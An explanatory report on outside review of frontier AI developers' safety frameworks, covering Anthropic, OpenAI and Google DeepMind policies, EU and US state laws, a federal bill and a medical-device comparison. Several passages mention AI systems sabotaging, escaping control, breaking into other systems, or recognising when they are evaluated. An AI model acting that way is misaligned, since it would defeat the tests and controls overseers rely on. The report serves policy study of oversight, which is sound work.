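# Third-party assessment of frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

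## What safety frameworks promise and what an outsider can check

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, sets out how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. These risks usually include chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. The developer writes the document, publishes it and decides when to revise it. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), all such frameworks have the same two purposes, to outline the developer's risk management practices and to justify the claim that those practices keep risk acceptable.

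When a developer writes its own rules and reports on its own conduct, outsiders have little evidence beyond its word. Third-party assessment is meant to provide independent evidence. The assessor may be a regulator, an auditor or an organisation that specialises in testing AI models, and it can examine the rules, the conduct or both.

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), and OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that December. Google DeepMind published the first version of *The Frontier Safety Framework* on May 17, 2024. That same month, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies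 what AI models can do and how developers manage the risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies with a framework by May 2025, and METR still counted twelve in June 2026. Six of the Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

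The twelve companies have more than twelve framework documents between them. METR's index of these texts, *Published company policies*, includes nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also redrafting its framework.

### One framework in detail

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic identifies what it does not promise. The policy covers four dangers, and for each one Anthropic defines a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stated safeguards.

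- Known chemical and biological weapons: a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage.
- Novel chemical and biological weapons: a model can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists (Anthropic suggests hundreds) whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
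- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets, and those systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.
- Automated research and development: either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation.

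Cyberattacks are missing from this list, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set thresholds for them. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear risks from its policy in February 2026, and that the policy doesn't explain why.

For each threshold, the policy lists Anthropic's own planned safeguards in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. For known weapons, the company promises to keep at least its present protections, which include classifiers that guard against misuse, access controls, deliberate attempts to break the safeguards, and security measures. It expects these to satisfy the industry recommendations too. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects, complete logs of its critical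 development work and regular assessments of its models' behaviour. The industry recommendation is much stricter: a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether through the product or through stolen model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model operates). That would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. An assessor who tested Anthropic against level 4 would be holding it to a standard that it does not promise to meet in its current policy.

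Stelling and colleagues describe an ideal in which a measure of the safeguards must reach a set level whenever a measure of risk reaches a matching one. A developer that cannot meet this requirement pauses. Anthropic follows this pattern loosely. It no longer lists required controls for future models in advance, which it considers too rigid, and instead looks for a convincing argument about the remaining risk. This lets the company adapt but gives an assessor fewer specific items to verify.

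The text is clearer about who makes decisions. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, a public account of the risks from its models and why the company thinks it can continue developing and deploying them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what happens next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

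The conditions for pausing have changed most. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic committed to stop if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It now commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model (one past the automated-research threshold) and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument. It must then match them before continuing. In other situations, the company says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

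Both triggers depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a proactive step towards a higher safety standard, not a response to an incident. An outsider can see that the delay happened, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the policy required it.

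Other developers combine similar parts differently. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two grades of threshold, "Critical" levels for severe harm and lower "Tracked" levels for significant harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) monitors three categories of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to the public. An assessor should notice that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in reviewing the resulting determinations, which does not commit it to doing so.

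### Who checks, and what they are checking

The terms for who carries out an assessment come from older industries. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines itself, as Anthropic does in its regular internal review of how it carries out its policy. In a second-party assessment, the examiner has a stake as a customer or partner, such as a bank that inspects a developer's safeguards before building a service on its model. In a third-party assessment, the examiner is independent of the developer and of its customers and partners. Homewood and colleagues give two reasons to want a third-party assessment: outsiders may doubt an internal team's findings, and employees sometimes tell an independent reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management.

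"Assessing a framework" can mean three things. An adequacy review evaluates whether the framework would keep risk acceptably low if the developer followed it. A compliance review checks whether the developer does what its framework says. A legal review determines whether the framework and the developer's conduct comply with the law. These reviews can reach different conclusions about the same developer, as the example of Larkfield, an invented developer, will show.

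Larkfield's framework has one threshold, for help with biological weapons. When a model reaches it, Larkfield must filter the public product, pay outside testers to attack the filter for fourteen days and get its safety officer's signature before release. Larkfield's first model reaches the threshold, and the company takes all three steps. It also obeys the local law, which requires it to publish the framework, publish any revision within thirty days and follow the published text. The framework is still inadequate, because nothing in it protects the model's weights and a thief could run a stolen copy without the filter.

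The next year Larkfield adds strong protection for the weights, and independent experts agree that the revised framework would keep the risk low. Then a rival announces a launch date, and Larkfield cuts the fourteen days of testing to four. The framework is now adequate, but Larkfield is not following it. With its third model, Larkfield follows the framework in full but breaks the law by publishing another sound revision after ninety days instead of thirty.

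In practice the second and third questions overlap. Stelling and colleagues point out that California's SB 53, a law on large frontier developers, allows fines when a developer violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Developers have also begun to write separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules, while the Preparedness Framework covers internal practices that go beyond those rules. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its main policy. An assessor therefore needs to establish first which document and which question the assessment covers.

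About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of its compliance with its safety policy. Under the policy, this review covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes". A clean result would be evidence that the reports came out on schedule and that the right people approved them, but not that the reports' reasoning was sound.

### Where tests of the model fit in

Assessing a safety framework takes more evidence than model evaluations provide. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, researchers give a model tasks related to a threat, such as breaking into a computer network, and record how well it performs. The result helps to settle whether the model has reached a threshold. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of September 2026, the company concluded after further evaluations that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access,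 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model that meets this threshold must have stronger safeguards. An assessor needs other evidence, such as tests of the safeguards, records of decisions and interviews, to find out whether the safeguards are strong enough, whether they were in place on the day of release and who decided that they sufficed.

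Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how near a model is to a threshold. If the model gets close enough to set off an alert, staff analyse the risk and apply a response plan. When the company later decides whether to accept the remaining risk of misuse, it considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what comparable public models can do and how often related harm has occurred. The argument about misaligned AI in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is similarly broad, resting on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities; others concern the company's ability to catch or limit harmful behaviour, and whether it has considered the right threats. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise when they are under evaluation more often than it believes, which would weaken the test results too.

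Testing a single model cannot always show whether a developer has met a threshold in its safety framework. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its automated-research threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but an assessor who had looked only at Mythos 5.2 would have missed the more important one, that the company had met the threshold.

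### What outsiders cannot see

The case for outside review rests on an information gap, which Homewood and colleagues place between the people who carry out a framework and practically everyone else, including customers, rival developers, governments, the company's own board and most of its employees. Vague wording widens the gap. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions like pausing, so even a reader who knew all the facts might be unable to tell whether the developer had kept its commitments.

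Some things are nonetheless open to anyone who reads the published documents with care.

| Part of the framework | What the published documents reveal | What takes access to records, systems or staff |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Which dangers the developer names, and which it has dropped since an earlier version | Which dangers its experts raised and then set aside |
| Capability thresholds | Whether the definition is precise enough to apply | How close unreleased models are, and how hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities |
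| Safeguards | The measures the developer lists and any results it publishes | Whether the measures cover internal tools as well as products, and how often they fail |
| Decision rights | Who has the final say | What those people read, and what objections they heard, before they decided |
| Conditions for pausing | The wording of the trigger, and any delay the developer announces | Whether the developer thought the trigger applied, and on what evidence |

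Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies judge whether the redactions are significant. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold, but the policy does not make clear whether any existing model counts if the threshold is met on the basis of future models. The Responsible Scaling Officer handles questions of interpretation.

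Outsiders can check considerably more when a developer gives them access to non-public information. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and to say whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

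In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had redacted a lot and that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. For the redacted parts, the public can rely on METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's, but it cannot examine the evidence.

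## What the law asks of a framework and who may judge it

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but lawmakers in Europe and three American states now require the largest developers to have one or something similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American state bills with rules abroad and finds four recurring measures, including safety frameworks. Lawmakers agree much less about who should judge these documents. California doesn't require anyone outside the developer to review them. Illinois will require an outside auditor to check compliance from 2028. In the European Union, the European Commission can decide whether a developer has done enough about the risks, and a bill in the US Congress would give a similar job to licensed private organisations.

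The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Regime | Document | Main contents | Who judges | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | A framework and a report on each model, both for the Commission | Risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, forecasts, responsibilities | The Commission, through its AI Office | Duties: August 2, 2025. Enforcement: August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
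| California SB 53 | A public framework | How the developer identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks | The Attorney General, by suing over a violation | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | A public framework | Close to California's list | The Attorney General, with a new oversight office | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
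| Illinois SB 315 | A public framework | Close to California's list | An independent auditor for compliance; the Attorney General for violations | January 1, 2027. Audits: January 1, 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | A public framework that meets federal minimum requirements | Thresholds, mitigations, security, incident response, governance | An auditor for compliance; for the largest developers, also a licensed organisation for adequacy | About a year after enactment, later for adequacy | $1 million per violation per day |
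| White House Accord (voluntary) | No public document | Internal controls on models | An external auditor and a committee of the board | Target dates: December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | None |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) does not require a safety framework by name, but Article 55 places four duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. Developers must: (1) evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave; (2) assess and mitigate systemic risks; (3) report serious incidents; and (4) protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

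The framework comes from the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted at the Commission's invitation. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. When the Code opened for signature in the summer of 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

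That chapter is the part that matters for frontier models. Under it, a signatory writes a framework that covers:

- the points in a model's life at which the developer will run extra, lighter evaluations
- the tiers into which it sorts each systemic risk, and why it considers the risk acceptable or unacceptable at each tier
- the safeguards it expects to need at each tier
- its estimate of when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far
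- whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on its decisions to go ahead
- who inside the company is responsible for each risk, and how the company will update the document

A signatory can choose some of the risks its framework covers, but four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. Anthropic signed the Code, so the framework it gives the Commission has to cover cyberattacks, even though its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer does.

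The signatory sends the Commission an unredacted framework within five business days of finalising it. At least once a year, it reviews whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The developer carries out both reviews itself. The Code calls for publishing only a summary of the framework, and only where publication would help people to assess or reduce systemic risks.

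For each model, the signatory also writes a Model Report, which sets out the risk assessment, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. Qualified independent evaluators must test the model in addition to the signatory's own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched early and properly for evaluators and found none. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. The evaluators examine the model rather than the framework.

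Article 43 of the AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Most developers of these systems assess themselves. A notified body takes part mainly when the system identifies people by their bodily features, or when the AI is part of a product, such as many medical devices, for which older law already requires outside review. A general-purpose model isn't a high-risk system in itself, so if a company builds a hiring tool on one, only the tool goes through Article 43.

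Under the Act, developers demonstrate their own compliance, and the Commission then supervises them. No body has to certify or approve a frontier model before release. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to use its full enforcement powers. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, with access that may extend to source code. It can also restrict a model's availability, require the developer to reduce a risk, or order the developer to withdraw the model from the European market. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

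The Commission judges whether a developer complies with the Act, which doesn't make every commitment in a framework legally binding. A signatory that skips a step in its framework gives the Commission good reason to ask questions, but it breaches Article 55 only if it fails in one of the four duties. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

### Three state laws

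California takes nearly the opposite approach and makes the developer's own promises enforceable. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). It requires a large developer to publish a company-wide framework explaining how it identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). The developer must also review the framework every year and publish any material change within thirty days, with a brief explanation (PolicyRisk, *California SB 53*).

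According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, a developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, or failing to follow its own framework. The fine depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. A second analysis for the Legislature shows that lawmakers lowered this limit from $10 million. It also shows a change that matters to assessors, which is that developers no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally. They instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

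Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. Developers may not misstate how well they comply with their frameworks, unless the statement is reasonable and made in good faith.

Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional developer from the previous section, protects its model weights with only a locked server room and a password policy, and describes this accurately in its framework. The Attorney General would have no clear ground for a fine under SB 53, because the law's penalties are for missing documents, false statements and broken promises.

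New York's RAISE Act now follows much the same pattern. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the bill New York's legislature had passed for requiring reasonable safeguards and barring companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Those provisions would have given the state a standard separate from the developer's promises. Lawmakers have since amended the act, so the 2025 paper isn't a reliable guide to the current text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) groups the amended version with California's law as part of a common template. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It also creates a permanent office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee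 developers.

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, made Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). As in California, only the Attorney General can enforce the law.

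LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), mentions rules on the auditor's access, how long developers keep the results, and publication. Illinois developers also have to report on risks from their internal use of models. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), they send regular summaries to the state's emergency management agency and report critical safety incidents to that agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. An auditor could compare these reports with the developer's internal records.

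An auditor in Illinois would catch Larkfield cutting its safeguard testing from fourteen days to four, but could find full compliance in the year of the locked server room. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares such auditors to accounting firms, which have a similar limitation, since an accountant who signs off a company's books doesn't certify that its business plan is good. California has so far done more to prepare the auditing profession than to require audits. SB 813 and AB 1405 provide for auditing standards and a register of auditors.

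### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would go further and have an outside body judge whether a framework is adequate. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would require a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the framework's contents. California has no such official. A developer could still draft its own rules, but it would have to cover every subject the Under Secretary required.

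The framework would have to address catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model behaving in one of a few ways, such as giving weapons help that people couldn't get elsewhere, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or a user. Harm that builds up over many small incidents would not count.

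Every large developer would then undergo an annual compliance audit. The auditor would report whether the company had substantially followed its framework, describe any material deviations and the company's reasons for them, and assess its internal controls. The company would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within thirty days of receiving it.

The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the framework, the company's governance, its monitoring and its safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to identify weaknesses and recommend corrections. This is a full adequacy review, so Larkfield's password policy would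 be a finding even if the company had followed it perfectly.

The bill's definition of "acceptable" mitigation is unusual for a safety standard because it weighs risk against benefit. Mitigation is acceptable if it reduces a model's catastrophic risk enough for the anticipated benefits to outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of both. Two models with the same remaining catastrophic risk could therefore get different verdicts if one was expected to lead to new antibiotics and the other only to better advertising. An IVO would need to estimate benefits as well as risks, and developers would have a reason to overstate the benefits.

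The adequacy reviews would also start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from when the first IVO with room for a client got its licence. If the rules took the full 180 days, the first compulsory reviews might not begin until a year and a half after enactment.

Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day.

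None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Its sponsors are revising it, and the main dispute is over state law. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targeted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan released an outline that would keep more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of that month. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

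People who want outside review had mixed opinions of the July text. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill limits state law and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. OpenAI supports the requirement for third-party audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

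### The White House Accord

While the bill waits, the same developers have promised the President something similar in outline. On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". An analysis in the National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. Each company monitors the abilities and behaviour of its models during training and deployment, with controls that cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and the possibility that a model breaks into other systems.
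2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, the monitoring and the detection of problems.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports from both groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

On December 3, the administration and the signatories set deadlines for some of these measures, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). The companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that same date to review compliance with the Accord, a weaker promise than the others.

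Everything in the Accord is voluntary, including the dates. Trump called it "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge. It also doesn't specify who counts as independent, what the auditor has to test or whether anyone outside the company will see the result. The signatories could meet every deadline and still produce six audits that nobody could compare. The minimum standards due in January are also internal, so an auditor who uses them will be checking each company against standards that industry wrote.

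The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees some of these gaps as strengths. Companies can pick a technically skilled auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and they can change their methods as the models change. Cato also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that broke its promises, because the company made them in public. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it for the Accord. Cato itself asks what "robust" controls are, whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and what happens when a new developer that never signed reaches the frontier. For now, the Accord's main practical value to an assessor is that external auditors will start work about a year before Illinois requires any, if the companies keep to the dates.

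### Should developers write their own rules?

Most of these regimes let the developer draft the document that outsiders will use to judge it. The argument for this is known as "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, develops the argument in more detail.

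They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in measures that don't work, but late rules may leave people exposed to serious harm. Developers hold much of the technical knowledge about the risks, so the law should let them design their own safeguards if they disclose what they do and why. Government bodies then check the claims, and their findings help lawmakers write better rules later. On this view, SB 53 is a first step, and lawmakers in 2025 shouldn't be expected to have known what a good framework would contain in 2028.

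There is also a political argument for basing the law on developers' frameworks, since the realistic alternative may have been no law. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed to gain support, while modest laws that mirrored what companies were already doing passed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill from 2024.

One objection is that a developer who writes its own rules also chooses what it can be punished for. Americans for Responsible Innovation raised the problem of companies updating their policies and argued that federal agencies should be able to set and enforce standards. SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less. Larkfield risks a fine of up to $1 million if it promises fourteen days of safeguard testing and does ten, but it probably risks nothing if it promises "appropriate" testing and does four. Stelling and colleagues found that most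 developers already use such phrases.

Developers can also choose where to put a commitment, since OpenAI and Anthropic both keep a compliance document separate from their voluntary policy. A strict commitment in the voluntary policy may not carry the same legal weight as one in the compliance document, and a court may eventually have to decide how far the two overlap. Outsiders can therefore learn little from a strong public policy about what is legally enforceable. The separation doesn't prove that either company has moved commitments around to avoid liability, because companies have ordinary reasons to keep a legal filing apart from a policy that staff use every day.

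Supporters can answer that publication limits the damage. A developer in California has to publish a material change to its framework and give a reason, so customers, journalists and rivals can see when it lowers a standard. This works for visible changes, such as dropping a whole category of risk, but works badly when a safeguard was vague from the start or its strength depends on details the developer keeps confidential.

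Checking is the weaker half of the arrangement. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an advocate from Fathom, the organisation that developed the IVO idea, complains that the public still relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. He has an interest in promoting IVOs, but his description fits California, where the state receives reports and the law doesn't provide for anyone to verify them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

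Having an outside body make the judgement answers the objection more directly. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King defends the federal bill because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute and has licensed organisations judge whether each framework would reduce catastrophic risk if the developer followed it. Developers would still design their own safeguards, but an outside organisation would decide whether they are good enough. The Commission can already make a similar judgement in Europe under Article 55.

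An independent verification organization (IVO) needs a reliable way to tell a good framework from a poor one. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), evaluations that measure what assessors want them to are still very hard to build, and experts agree little about which risks matter most and how they would arise. An IVO could therefore confidently approve a poor framework, and its approval might reassure people more than the developer's word did.

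The argument for letting developers write their own frameworks is much stronger than the argument for letting them decide what is sufficient. Their technical knowledge is a good reason to let them write the first draft, but not to treat that draft as sufficient, as the laws in California and Illinois come close to doing. An assessor working under either law should read earlier versions of a framework as well as the current one, because a developer that weakens a commitment and then meets the weaker version will pass a compliance audit.

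## How medical devices are assessed and how much of that carries over

Medical device assessment is the most developed precedent for outside review of AI developers. The maker of a pacemaker or a diagnostic app writes its own safety file, much as an AI developer writes its own safety framework, and an outside reviewer then examines the file. Governments have had about fifty years to learn which problems this review catches or misses.

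### One app through the European procedure

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), or Medical Device Regulation (MDR), covers products from sticking plasters to heart valves, as well as medical software. An invented phone app, Stitchline, serves as an example here. A patient at home after an operation photographs the wound, and a hospital nurse receives a report from the app on whether the wound looks infected.

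The manufacturer first states the intended use. It might write that Stitchline helps nurses decide whether an adult should come back to hospital after routine abdominal surgery, and that it is unsuitable for burns or children. Under the European Union's classification rules, the risk class depends on this statement. The same software sold as a photo diary, with no medical claim, wouldn't be a medical device.

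The MDR has four classes, from I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to III (high risk). Rule 11 assigns software to a class mainly according to the harm that a wrong answer could do:

- Class III: the software informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and a wrong decision could cause death or permanent damage to someone's health.
- Class IIb: a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health or make surgery necessary.
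- Class IIa: the software informs such decisions, but less is at stake.
- Class I: all other software.

Software that monitors the body is normally in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs and a sudden change could put the patient in immediate danger.

A missed infection could mean a second operation, so Stitchline belongs in class IIb. The manufacturer determines the class itself, as the Finnish regulator Fimea explains, and the notified body checks it later. Few medical apps end up in class I. In its guide *Software as Medical Device in Europe*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects much stand-alone software to fall in the higher classes, because most of it gives doctors information that they use in diagnosis or treatment. COCIR, a trade association for medical imaging and health software, complains in its position paper *EU MDR Targeted Revision Classification Rule 11* that Rule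 11 is ambiguous and makes Europe a less attractive place to launch a product.

Next, the manufacturer compiles its safety file. The manufacturer lists what could go wrong, such as bad lighting or skin tones that were rare in the training photographs, estimates how likely and how serious each hazard is, and adds measures to reduce the risk. It then has to show that the benefit justifies the remaining risk. It also needs clinical evidence, perhaps a study comparing the app's answers with surgeons' diagnoses of several hundred patients. The company also runs a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing products, controlling changes, choosing suppliers and handling complaints.

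For most class I products, the manufacturer can stop there and declare that the product complies. Stitchline needs a notified body, usually a private testing company, which the manufacturer chooses and pays. Auditors visit the manufacturer to check whether the quality system works in practice, and specialists read the technical documentation, which includes the risk file and the clinical evidence. The specialists read it for every class III device, but if a company makes many similar class IIb apps, they may read it only for a representative app.

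Once the notified body has no more objections, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years, and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the app and sell it throughout the EU. After that, the notified body audits the company at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The manufacturer must report serious incidents to national authorities, most of them within 15 days, and regularly update its safety analysis. Significant changes to the app need the notified body's approval, although a proposed reform would let the manufacturer and the notified body agree on some changes in advance.

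Because Stitchline relies on AI and needs assessment by a notified body, it also counts as a high-risk system under the AI Act. The reform in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would have removed most of the Act's direct requirements for medical devices. EU legislators decided in May 2026 to keep them, according to MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026).

### Three American routes

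In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices itself, although accredited outside reviewers help with some of the less risky ones. It sorts devices into three classes. *Safe before sale* (2023), a study by the British Ada Lovelace Institute of what AI regulators can learn from the FDA, describes these classes as low risk, medium risk and potentially severe harm. Most class I (low-risk) devices need no review before sale. For the rest, the route to market depends on the risk and on whether a similar device is already being sold.

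- 510(k) clearance: the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. Most class II devices take this route.
- De Novo classification: the device has low or medium risk but no predicate. The FDA reviews it directly and, if it accepts the evidence, creates a new device type with its own safety conditions. Later products can use the device as their predicate.
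- Premarket approval: the manufacturer of a class III device has to provide scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that this particular device is safe and effective.

Stitchline would probably need 510(k) clearance if a similar app existed and De Novo classification if it were the first of its kind. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that only about 2% of medical software is in class III, the class that generally requires premarket approval. People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually have that process in mind.

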